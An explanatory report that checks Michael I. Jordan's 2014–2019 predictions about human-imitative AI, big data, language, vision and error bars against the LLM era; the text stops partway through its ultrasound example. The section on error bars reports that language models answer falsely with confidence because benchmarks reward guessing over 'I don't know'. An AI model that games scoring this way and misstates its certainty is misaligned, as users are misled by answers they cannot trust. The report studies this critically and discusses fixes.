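# How Michael I. Jordan's predictions about human-imitative AI held up in the era of large language models

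## What did Michael I. Jordan predict between 2014 and 2019?

Michael I. Jordan is an American statistician and machine-learning researcher, for many years a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and later also at Inria in Paris. In the 1980s he designed an early recurrent neural network, a type of network that uses its own earlier output as input. In 2003 he, David Blei and Andrew Ng published latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method for finding the topics in a large collection of documents. According to the podcast host Lex Fridman, the researchers Jordan mentored include Ng, Zoubin Ghahramani and Yoshua Bengio.

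Between 2014 and 2019, Jordan argued publicly that machines that imitate human thought were far off and that the pressing work was to build reliable systems out of data, people and decisions. A few years later, large language models (LLMs) reached the general public. Developers train these neural networks on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, then usually train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. The arrival of LLMs tested Jordan's claims in different ways, because only one claim had a date, others were open-ended doubts about what machines could do, and several were arguments about what researchers should work on.

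### The three texts

In September 2014 Jordan took questions on Reddit's machine-learning forum. When a user asked how he would spend a hypothetical billion dollars, he said he would build "a NASA-size program focusing on natural language processing", the branch of computing that deals with human language. He thought deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had done well at recognizing objects in pictures, but he was "much less convinced" by its results on language. He also doubted that huge amounts of data and "black-box learning architectures" were the right approach to language. The computational linguist Christopher Manning quoted these answers in a December 2015 column, which Nautilus reprinted as *Last Words* (2017). Manning shared Jordan's doubt about the results on language but not his doubt about the approach.

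The journalist Lee Gomes (2014) conducted a longer interview with Jordan on 3 October 2014 for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, titled *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*. The questions ranged from brain-inspired chips to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

Jordan disliked the result, and on 22 October he published a rebuttal on a Berkeley laboratory's blog. He objected to the framing, particularly the words "delusions" in the headline and "boondoggles" in the line under it. He wrote that big data was "a transformative topic, one that is changing academia", and that he did not think it a delusion at all. Domagoj (2014) forwarded the sentence containing that quotation to a university mailing list the next day, in *Thoughts on big data from Michael Jordan*. Bob, a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's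 blog, treated the affair in a post as one more reason to mistrust journalists.

Gomes answered in the comments under that post. He wrote that he had the conversation on tape, and that he had typed up a transcript, edited it and sent it to Jordan, who returned it "with a few minor corrections". Gomes said Jordan had seen and approved everything except the headline, which an editor at the magazine wrote, and the lead-in paragraph, which he wrote himself. Gomes also quoted a line from the rebuttal in which Jordan granted that the core of the article was "me in my own words".

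Only Gomes reports the approval, but Jordan's concession is consistent with it. This report therefore treats the answers in the interview as Jordan's claims, but not the headline or lead-in. The difference matters for computer vision. According to the lead-in, people are "no further along with computer vision than we were with physics" when Newton sat under his apple tree. Jordan actually told Gomes that saying deep learning had solved vision was like saying the falling apple had explained all of physics, when it had explained "something more about forces and acceleration". He called that step important. The lead-in leaves out this acknowledgement of progress, so anyone who judges Jordan by it will fault him for something he did not say. Gomes also said that the printed text covered barely half of their discussion, so Jordan's silence on a topic there proves little.

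Jordan set out his position at length in an essay, "Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet". He posted it on Medium in April 2018, and the *Harvard Data Science Review* republished it in 2019 alongside replies from other scholars. In it he complains that people use one term, AI, for three different projects:

- **Human-imitative AI** is the field's original aim, to build a machine that has human-level intelligence and seems, at least mentally, like one of us.
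- **Intelligence augmentation (IA)** uses computation and data to extend what people can do. A search engine extends memory, and a translation program extends the ability to communicate.
- **Intelligent infrastructure (II)** is a large network of computation, data and physical things that supports human life, such as a transport or medical system.

Jordan argues in the essay that success in human-imitative AI is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for solving the important problems in IA and II. In Synced's *Michael I. Jordan Interview* (November 2018), he gave the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi Chuxing as an example of why it isn't necessary. DiDi runs a two-sided market in which riders make requests, drivers respond, and the price adjusts in real time. He said the system is "not super intelligent", yet it moves people around a city.

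Jordan illustrated the other half with directions to the airport. A navigation program that sends every driver down the same fast road will jam it, even if the advice would be good for any one driver. Road space is scarce, so something has to determine who gets it. Jordan preferred a market in which people in a hurry pay more, which a smarter navigation program in each car would not create.

The "not sufficient" half of Jordan's claim is easier to dispute, because a machine with human-level intelligence could presumably design markets too, as human economists do. Jordan thought the categories could overlap. He told Synced that he separated them "to help the clarity of thought", and he expected human-imitative systems to become better players in some sophisticated markets, such as stock exchanges, where the two ideas would "come together".

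The essay also called on universities to bring the social sciences, the cognitive sciences and the humanities into the design of such systems. Wright (2018) highlighted this call in *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice for the Computing Community Consortium.

In the Synced interview, Jordan said that most applications in actual use could run on a laptop, with exceptions such as self-driving cars and searches through huge amounts of data. He thought some hardware companies kept promoting heavy computation because it made them money, whether or not it worked. This may well have been right about 2018, but it was a poor guide to the next few years. Developers got from the modest language models of 2018 to the large ones that followed by scaling, which means improving a model by increasing its size, its training data and the computation used to train it.

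### The claims and how to score them

In the table, an error bar is a stated range of uncertainty around an estimate or prediction. Provenance is a record of where data came from, what people inferred from it, and whether that inference applies to the case at hand.

| Date and place | Claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014, on Reddit | "Much less convinced" that huge data and black-box learning are the way to handle language | Undated doubt about capability |
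| October 2014, to Gomes | A "big-data winter" in "a two- to five-year span" | Dated forecast |
| October 2014, to Gomes | Cluttered scenes, and what-if questions about them, are "far beyond the capability of today's machines" | Undated doubt about capability |
| October 2014, to Gomes | There will probably never be "a single moment" when a new intelligent entity arrives; abilities will accumulate slowly | Undated doubt about capability |
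| October 2014, to Gomes | All predictions from data need error bars, and getting this right "will take decades" | Argument about priorities |
| April 2018, in the essay | "For the foreseeable future" computers will not match humans at reasoning abstractly about real-world situations | Undated doubt about capability |
| April 2018, in the essay | Human-imitative AI is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for IA and II | Argument about priorities |
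| April 2018, in the essay | Society needs a new branch of engineering for systems of data, people and decisions, with provenance among its concerns | Argument about priorities |

Each claim gets one of four verdicts. *Borne out* means that events went as the claim's wording required, and *not borne out* means that they went the other way. *Mixed* means that parts of the claim fared differently. *Cannot be scored* means that the claim is too vague to be proved wrong or that it is too early to judge. Arguments about priorities are not strictly predictions. The fair test for them is whether the problem Jordan pointed to persisted, and whether progress in human-imitative AI solved it.

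The undated doubts are hard to score, mainly because of their wording. A forecast for October 2019 can be checked by November 2019, but "for the foreseeable future" has no end date. Most readers in 2018 would have taken it to mean that, for the next ten years or so, they need not plan for machines that could reason abstractly. This is the reading to score, because the arrival of such machines by 2026 would count against it. Taken literally, the phrase covers only what people could foresee in 2018, and no later event could refute it, because capable language models that came as a surprise were by definition not foreseeable. The planning reading is still loose, since the ten years are a guess at what Jordan had in mind and "reason abstractly" needs a test of its own.

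### The big-data winter

"Big data" was the catch-all term in the early 2010s for collecting and analyzing very large datasets. When Gomes asked what might happen to the field if it stayed on its current path, Jordan answered that companies had overpromised and the bubble would burst. He said that in two to five years people would say the whole thing "came and went", and that for a period afterward it would be "very hard to get resources to do data analysis". He added, "I am predicting that." Two to five years from the interview was October 2016 to October 2019.

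His reason was that analysts who test many combinations of attributes will find some that match an outcome only by chance. In a table with a row for each person and a column for each attribute, such as age, city or job, analysts look for combinations of columns that go with some outcome, such as a heart attack. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of columns, and thirty columns already give 2³⁰, or about a billion. If an analyst tests a million combinations that have nothing to do with heart attacks, at the customary threshold that lets through 5% of chance results, about 50,000 will look like discoveries. Jordan compared this to billions of monkeys typing, one of which will write Shakespeare. Companies that act on such findings will sometimes get lucky and sometimes make terrible decisions, and they won't know in advance which.

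The statistical argument is sound. The inference from it to a funding collapse is much weaker, because the argument doesn't establish how soon customers will notice the bad inferences or whether they will then stop paying.

Worldwide revenue from "big data and business analytics" kept growing, according to the market-research firm IDC, which counts hardware, software and services in that category. IDC's *Worldwide Big Data and Business Analytics Revenues Forecast to Reach $187 Billion*, from May 2016, put 2015 revenue at nearly $122 billion. Later that year IDC gave $130.1 billion for 2016. Its forecast for 2017 was $150.8 billion, according to StorageNewsletter's *Big Data and Business Analytics Revenues to Reach $150.8 Billion in 2017* (2017), and its figure for 2018 was $166 billion, according to destinationCRM's *IDC Predicts Strong Growth for Big Data and Business Analytics* (2018).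 In April 2019, six months before Jordan's window closed, IDC (2019) expected $189.1 billion for the year, 12.0% more than in 2018. The exact growth is uncertain because these are estimates and forecasts, and IDC revised its base between releases. But the 2019 figure was close to the $187 billion IDC had forecast three years earlier, and a big-data winter would have pushed revenue well below that forecast.

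IDC's category is broad and includes much ordinary business reporting. Jordan was worried about "important projects", which might include research that no company pays for. U.S. federal budgets provide a second check. NITRD (2018), the program that coordinates federal computing research, reported $683.2 million for large-scale data management and analysis in fiscal year 2017 and an estimated $705.9 million for 2018. The agency figures in a later NITRD report add up to about $949 million for 2019.

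That jump overstates the field's growth. It came from the National Institutes of Health, whose spending under this heading rose from $228.1 million to $500.0 million. The other agencies' combined spending was roughly flat, at about $455 million in 2017 and $449 million in 2019. The categories had also changed. By 2019 NITRD had a separate heading for AI, with $627.7 million under it, and some of the older data work may have moved there. The National Science Foundation, for example, reported less for data analysis in 2019 than in 2017, but $235.0 million for AI. Either way, the figures suggest that money for data analysis was not hard to get.

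The phrase "big data" did fade, so Jordan was partly right that people would stop talking about it. But they stopped mostly because they had a new name for much of the same work, not because they had decided it was wrong. By November 2018 Jordan was complaining to Synced about the new name: "Right now everyone is lumping everything into AI".

The verdict on the big-data winter is *not borne out*. Jordan's forecast has two possible defenses, but neither is convincing. Gomes's question was conditional, so Jordan could say that the field changed course in time. But in 2018 he named uncertainty as what AI discussions still overlooked, so by his own account the field had not changed enough. He could also say that the two to five years applied only to the change of opinion, and that the shortage of money would come later. But no shortage followed after 2019 either, and investors went on to fund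 the LLM boom.

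## How did his doubts about machine language, vision and reasoning hold up?

### Language: the problem and the method

The models behind that boom came out of natural language processing, the field on which Jordan had wanted to spend a billion dollars. He had explained on Reddit, as Nautilus records, that language offered "highly structured inference problems" and bore on the nature of thought while staying practical. Language then became the main route to general-purpose AI, which bore out his choice of problem. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of deep learning, also named language as a big target at about the time of his Reddit comments. They expected deep learning to succeed at it, while Jordan was unconvinced.

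He told Gomes that he would start with a narrow domain, such as geography. Progress would depend on how much data the domain had and on how much one could pay people "to write down some of those things they knew". He expected systems to expand from there, as speech recognition had gone from single words to whole sentences.

LLMs reversed that order. A developer trains a neural network on a huge and varied collection of text. The network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, next piece of a word), and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the word that really came next. The error, called the loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct word. The loss on a word is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.3 if it was one tenth. Nobody programs rules of grammar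 or facts about rivers into the network, but guessing the next word well often requires grammar and facts, so the network picks up a good deal of both.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues measured how the loss falls as models grow. When neither data nor computation was the bottleneck, it followed a simple formula:

L(N) = (N꜀ / N)^0.076

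Here N is the number of parameters and N꜀ is a constant. Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a cut of 16%. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times the parameters. These gains were small for the increase in size, but they were predictable, so a company could estimate how well a very large model would perform before paying for it.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters that could take on a new task after a few examples in its prompt, without retraining. It got about 80% of three-digit additions right, although it wasn't built for arithmetic. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than guessing. So in 2020 the method clearly worked, but some of Jordan's doubt about meaning still held.

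The best case for Jordan today comes from Kaplan, who led the work on the scaling law. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Much of that progress happens after the next-word stage, in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same next-word loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly interprets OpenAI's figures as showing that the next-word stage barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

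This counts against the idea that more text and bigger models explain everything. But it gives little support to Jordan's doubt, because the better algorithms are mostly better ways of training black boxes. Many of them also produce large gains only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that might save 10% on a small training run and make a large one four times as efficient. A real example is the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, which replaced an older recurrent design. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Kaplan himself still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

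The next-word stage of training has also started improving again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measured this on a small set of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Jordan doubted something close to this in 2014.

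Jordan's doubt about deep learning as a method was *not borne out*, but he worded it mildly at first and never said that the approach would fail. In the rebuttal that Lev-Ari (2014) reposted in *Michael I. Jordan*, he saw nothing wrong with "gathering lots of data and trying things out". His view had hardened by June 2018, the month OpenAI published its first GPT model. Lohr (2018), in *Is There a Smarter Path to Artificial Intelligence?*, quoted him as saying of deep learning that "there is no real intelligence there" and that too much trust in "brute force algorithms" was misplaced.

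### The California river question

Jordan gave Gomes an example of a good language problem: "What's the second-biggest city in California that is not near a river?" The question is harder than it looks, partly because it can be read in two ways.

The natural reading is to remove every city near a river and then take the second-biggest of those left. California's largest cities are, in order, Los Angeles, San Diego, San Jose, San Francisco, Fresno, Sacramento, Long Beach and Oakland. If "near" means that a river runs through the city or along its edge, only San Francisco and Oakland remain from this list, and the answer is Oakland. On the other reading, "not near a river" merely describes the second-biggest city in California, which is San Diego. The San Diego River runs through San Diego, so the question would have no correct answer.

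"Near" is also vague. If it means within 100 kilometers, San Francisco and Oakland are excluded too, because the Napa River is closer than that. "River" is vague too, since the Los Angeles River is a concrete channel for much of its length. Someone who didn't count it or the seasonal San Diego River would answer San Diego.

In 2014, search engines mostly looked for pages whose words matched the query. A page about cities near rivers matches almost every word of this query, and the word that reverses the meaning, "not", is too common to help much in choosing a page. Jordan pointed out this weakness himself. Also, probably no page contained the answer, which someone had to work out by filtering a list and then ranking it.

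Jordan had worked on another way to do this with Percy Liang and Dan Klein. *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics* (2011) describes their system, which turned a question about geography into a logical formula and ran the formula on a database. Such a system can treat "not" exactly, but it can answer only what its database covers, and someone has to define "near" for it. An LLM needs no such database and can state which sense of "near" it is using before it answers, but nothing in its design guarantees that it will apply "not" correctly every time.

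### Vision

Jordan was right in 2014 that cluttered scenes and questions such as "What if I sit down on that?" were "far beyond the capability of today's machines". In *VQA* (2015), Antol, Agrawal and colleagues asked people and the software of the day open-ended questions about pictures. People scored about 83% and the best system about 58%.

Machines closed that gap within seven years. Chen, Wang and colleagues reported in *PaLI* (2022) that a Google model scored 84.3% on a revised version of the test, which made guessing harder by pairing each question with two similar pictures that have different answers.

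A high score on that test did not mean that a model could see as well as a person. *BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on tasks people do at a glance, such as judging which of two marked points is closer to the camera. People got about 96% right. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, got about 51%, and guessing would have scored about 38%.

Those models came before the reasoning models, so the result is poor evidence about 2026. But it shows that a model could answer most everyday questions about pictures and still misjudge distances in them, which matter for physical tasks such as sitting down. Jordan also mentioned how "a person or a robot would interact with that scene", which is harder than answering questions about it and which an exam can't fully test.

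The claim was *borne out* as worded, because it was only about "today's machines". It gave no date by which they would catch up, and it no longer fairly describes what machines can do with pictures.

### The Turing test

When asked whether a machine would pass the Turing test in his lifetime, Jordan predicted "a slow accumulation of capabilities" with no single moment when a new intelligent entity arrives. He thought the test would become "a media event, but something that's not really important".

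Jones and Bergen ran the test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular humanlike character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. Without that instruction, they picked it 36% of the time.

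The size of that difference supports Jordan's low opinion of the test. The same model passed or failed depending on how it had been told to act, so the test measured how well the model played a role at least as much as it measured intelligence. The result made headlines, but developers kept judging their models on other abilities, such as mathematics and programming. Jordan's view of the test's importance was *borne out*.

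His broader forecast was partly right. Abilities did build up over many models, and there is still no agreed date on which machines became intelligent. But he was wrong to predict that progress would be slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability, found strong evidence of acceleration in three, and attributed it to reasoning models.

A model's abilities can also change abruptly while a measurement changes gradually. The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This drop of about 16% matches one tenfold step in the 2020 formula, although the two figures come from different data and the later models did not improve through size alone.

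### Abstract reasoning

Jordan's boldest claim about capability, made in his 2018 essay, was that computers would not match humans at reasoning abstractly about real-world situations "for the foreseeable future". On the reading adopted earlier, he was advising people not to plan for such machines for about ten years.

In mathematics that advice was badly wrong. In 2020 GPT-3 got a fifth of three-digit additions wrong. Five years later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI has since reported groundbreaking results from a newer model, according to overfeed.news. In November 2026 researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

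But Jordan wrote about real-world situations, and mathematics is a poor substitute for them. A mathematical problem comes with all the information needed to solve it, and a computer can often check the solution. In a hospital or a business, someone has to decide which facts matter, many of those facts are missing, and it may take years to learn whether a decision was right.

Science is a little closer to Jordan's claim. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts in the relevant field got 65% right and GPT-4 got 39%. In September 2024, OpenAI reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* that o1, an early reasoning model, beat the experts the company had recruited for comparison. These problems were still well defined, because an expert had already decided which facts mattered.

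Software is closer again, because real programs are messy and the people who ask for changes often leave out what they want. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it used to grow three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as training computation, then sped up in 2024 and 2025 without a matching rise in computation. The original test has since mostly run out of tasks that are hard enough, as *My picture of the present in AI* notes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure even as they improve.

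The essay also named four problems that Jordan thought people were neglecting because of the excitement about deep learning. One was uncertainty, which concerns reliability more than reasoning. The other three have gone as follows.

**Meaning and reasoning in language.** LLMs have largely solved this problem. Jordan asked for language systems that reason, and a model that reads a physics problem in English and works out the answer is doing that. Philosophers can still argue about whether LLMs understand anything.

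Language models did well on one early test of causal reasoning and poorly on another. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues asked which of two real quantities, such as altitude and temperature, causes the other, and GPT-4-era models were right up to 97% of the time. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), Jin, Liu and colleagues replaced the names with letters, described which variables were correlated, and asked whether a causal conclusion followed. Seventeen models did little better than chance. The likely explanation is that the models remembered from their training text that altitude affects temperature, but could not work out causes from scratch.

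Both tests are older than today's reasoning models. Models have since become good at fixing software, which involves practical causal reasoning. A model can experiment to find the cause of a fault, changing one line, running the program again and checking whether the fault has gone. This is weaker evidence that models can reason about causes in medicine or economic policy, where experiments are slow or impossible and much of the data shows only correlation.

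Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes agents that run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents, so AI systems can pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. Jordan wanted systems that also formulate long-term goals, but people at Anthropic still delegate the work to the agents.

Jordan's doubts about abstract reasoning have a mixed record, with more evidence against him than for him. Anyone who took his advice in 2018 would have been unprepared for machines that answer graduate-level science questions and do skilled software work. But his exact claim was about matching humans in real-world situations, and the evidence that machines can do this is thinner, particularly where they can't test their conclusions. He also called for well-designed cooperation between people and computers, and engineers who delegate hours of work to agents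 are a fair example of that. His ten-year prediction runs until 2028, and at the present pace the rest of it may be proved wrong before then.

### The artificial chemist

Jordan also used chemical engineering to argue against putting the imitation of people first. Engineers worked out the principles of chemical factories directly. Nobody developed the field, he wrote in the essay, by first creating an artificial chemist and having it work out how to build a factory. He thought people who wanted useful systems should take the same direct approach and not wait for a humanlike intelligence to build them.

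AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, is a good example of what he meant. Jumper, Evans and colleagues described a network designed around the geometry of proteins and the evolutionary relations between them in *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). It can't hold a conversation or plan an experiment as a human biologist can, but it solved much of a fifty-year-old problem, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

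AI research itself went the other way. Companies first built general models by training them to imitate human writing, and now use those models to help build the next ones. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, but an independent analysis found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

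Estimates differ on how much of that doubling is due to AI. METR, which did the analysis, attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for less than 50%. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computers. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × computation^0.45, so doubling labor alone speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. For the pace to double, computation must double too.

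Even by the lower estimate, general models play a substantial part in designing their successors. Jordan used his example of an artificial chemist to make that kind of thing sound absurd. He was right that a useful system need not wait for a humanlike one, but wrong to treat the humanlike one as a detour, at least in software, where a model can test its ideas on the same computers it runs on. A chemical factory is a harder case because someone still has to build the plant and test it.

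## Did the problems of reliability, provenance and infrastructure persist?

Jordan thought that even very capable AI would leave people with the work of making it reliable, keeping track of its data, and organizing transport, medicine and markets around it, so his arguments about priorities did not depend on AI staying weak. By 2026 AI had become capable enough to test that view.

### Error bars in language models

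In 2014 Jordan told Gomes that much of the machine-learning literature lacked error bars. He compared analyzing data without them to building thousands of bridges "without any actual science" and said many of those bridges would fall down. Civil engineers eventually learned to guarantee their bridges, and he expected it to take decades for data analysts to guarantee their results in the same way.

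Jordan still held this view on 30 November 2026, when he appeared on the podcast Scaling Theory. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI's Knowledge Problem*, the host, Thibault Schrepel, summarized Jordan's argument that language models have no error bars and sound equally certain whatever anyone tells them.

LLMs compute a probability for every possible next word, but these probabilities apply to the wording, not to whether the answer is correct. A model may split its probability among five phrasings of the same correct answer, and chatbots don't normally show the numbers. Users need calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

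Models seem to start out fairly well calibrated and lose some of that calibration later. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's confidence matched its accuracy well after next-word training, but less well after reinforcement learning. The good match after next-word training is expected, because if a model could lower its loss just by raising or lowering its confident probabilities, training would tend to make that change.

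Good calibration doesn't prevent false answers. Kalai and colleagues showed that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after next-word training. No pattern lets the model work out a person's birthday, and the number of facts that appear once is a guide to how many never appear.

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

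They propose stating the penalty for a mistake in the question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the required confidence. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% confident should decline to answer, because answering would earn 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average. A model that is 95% confident should answer, because it would earn half a point on average.

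OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got slightly more answers right, so it would rank higher on accuracy alone, but it also got almost three times as many wrong as the newer model.

The same trade-off remained in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business, and its net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of only 46, because it gave false answers to about 22% of all questions, or roughly 70% of those it didn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer right but had the best net score, 54, because it declined to answer far more often. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, gave false answers to just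 4% of the questions it didn't get right.

| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% |

So developers can get models to decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong, and some do this much more than others. Graders have also begun to reward models for it. In the latest version of its overall intelligence index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 5% of the weight to avoiding false answers and 10% to accuracy on the same questions.

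Holding back an answer is a crude error bar because it sorts answers into only two groups. Forecasting is a stricter test because forecasters have to give probabilities. The forecasting site Metaculus scores these with a logarithm, as developers do when they train LLMs. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance has a loss of 4.6, compared with 1.2 for someone who gave it 30%, so the score penalizes overconfidence heavily.

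Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier they had led by 20 points. Badly overconfident bots could hardly have tied with professionals under this scoring, though a tie doesn't measure calibration directly, because a forecaster can also score well by being better informed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion using different questions.

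Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes most of these bots as specialized systems, usually from forecasting startups, and estimates that general models are about six months behind them. He also thinks it is still unclear how well AI handles less conventional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. In Wilson's comparison, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

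Jordan's 2014 claim about error bars is *borne out* so far. Twelve years later, leading models still give many false answers, and most of the tests that developers compete on have rewarded guessing. His 2026 version is overstated, because AI systems can produce good probabilities when a task requires them, although the chatbots most people use seldom offer any.

### Error bars for a black box

Jordan also worked on the problem himself. He co-wrote *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which describes a way to get valid error bars from a model without understanding or trusting it.

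The method suits a common situation in science, where a model can make predictions for a great many cases but people have measured the true answer for only a few. First, take the model's average prediction over the many unlabeled cases. Then work out how far off the model is, on average, on the few labeled cases, and subtract that:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

Here f is the model's prediction, N is the number of unlabeled cases, n is the number of labeled ones, and Y is the true answer. The 95% error bar is

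± 1.96 × √(s²/n + v²/N)

where s is the standard deviation of the model's errors and v is the standard deviation of its predictions.

In an invented example, a model's predictions on 10,000 cases average 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.4. On 100 labeled cases, the predictions are too high by 0.05 on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. The corrected estimate is 0.55, with an error bar of 1.96 × √(0.09/100 + 0.16/10,000), or about ±0.06. If the true answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, the error bar from the 100 labels alone would be about ±0.10, and reaching ±0.06 would take roughly 270 labels.

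Someone who simply trusted the model would report 0.60 ± 0.01, which looks far more precise but ignores the model's errors. Nearly all of the real uncertainty comes from the 100 labeled cases, so another million predictions would barely reduce it.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on AlphaFold, the protein-structure system. Biologists wanted to know whether cells chemically modify proteins more often in regions that have no fixed shape. An earlier study had used AlphaFold to identify those regions and treated its predictions as measurements, which greatly overstated the link and gave an error bar that was much too narrow. With the method's correction, researchers needed 316 labeled observations to establish the link, compared with 799 without AlphaFold's predictions. The reduction was smaller in other cases, such as a question about gene expression that took 764 labels instead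 of 900.

AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, but the biologists needed an error bar on a conclusion that rests on thousands of predictions, and the scores don't provide one. Statisticians are still refining the approach. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) deals with how to spend a limited budget for labels.

The method puts error bars on averages and other summaries, so it can't show whether a single answer from a chatbot is right. It also needs labeled cases that resemble the rest, although Angelopoulos and colleagues can correct for some kinds of difference. If the labels come from an old machine and the new cases from a new one, the correction may be wrong.

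### The ultrasound and the missing record

In the 2018 essay, Jordan described a problem of this kind that his own family had faced. During an ultrasound of his pregnant wife, a geneticist pointed out white spots around the fetus's heart. She said they were markers for Down syndrome and that the risk was now 1 in 20. The couple could find out for certain through amniocentesis, in which a doctor uses a needle to draw fluid from around the fetus, but the procedure had about a 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus.

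Jordan traced the 1 in 20 figure to researchers in Britain, who had established the link about a decade earlier using a lower-resolution machine. He concluded that the newer machine was probably showing specks of noise that the older one would have missed. When he told the geneticist, she said this explained why Down syndrome diagnoses had gone up a few years before, when the new machine arrived. The couple decided against amniocentesis, and their daughter was born healthy.

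The British study could have been sound. The mistake was applying its risk figure, which held for spots on the old machine, to spots on the new one. Suppose the old machine showed spots in 100 pregnancies, five of them with Down syndrome, a risk of 1 in 20. If noise makes the new machine show spots in 400 other pregnancies as well, with hardly any more cases among them, the risk for a woman whose scan shows spots is about 1 in 100.

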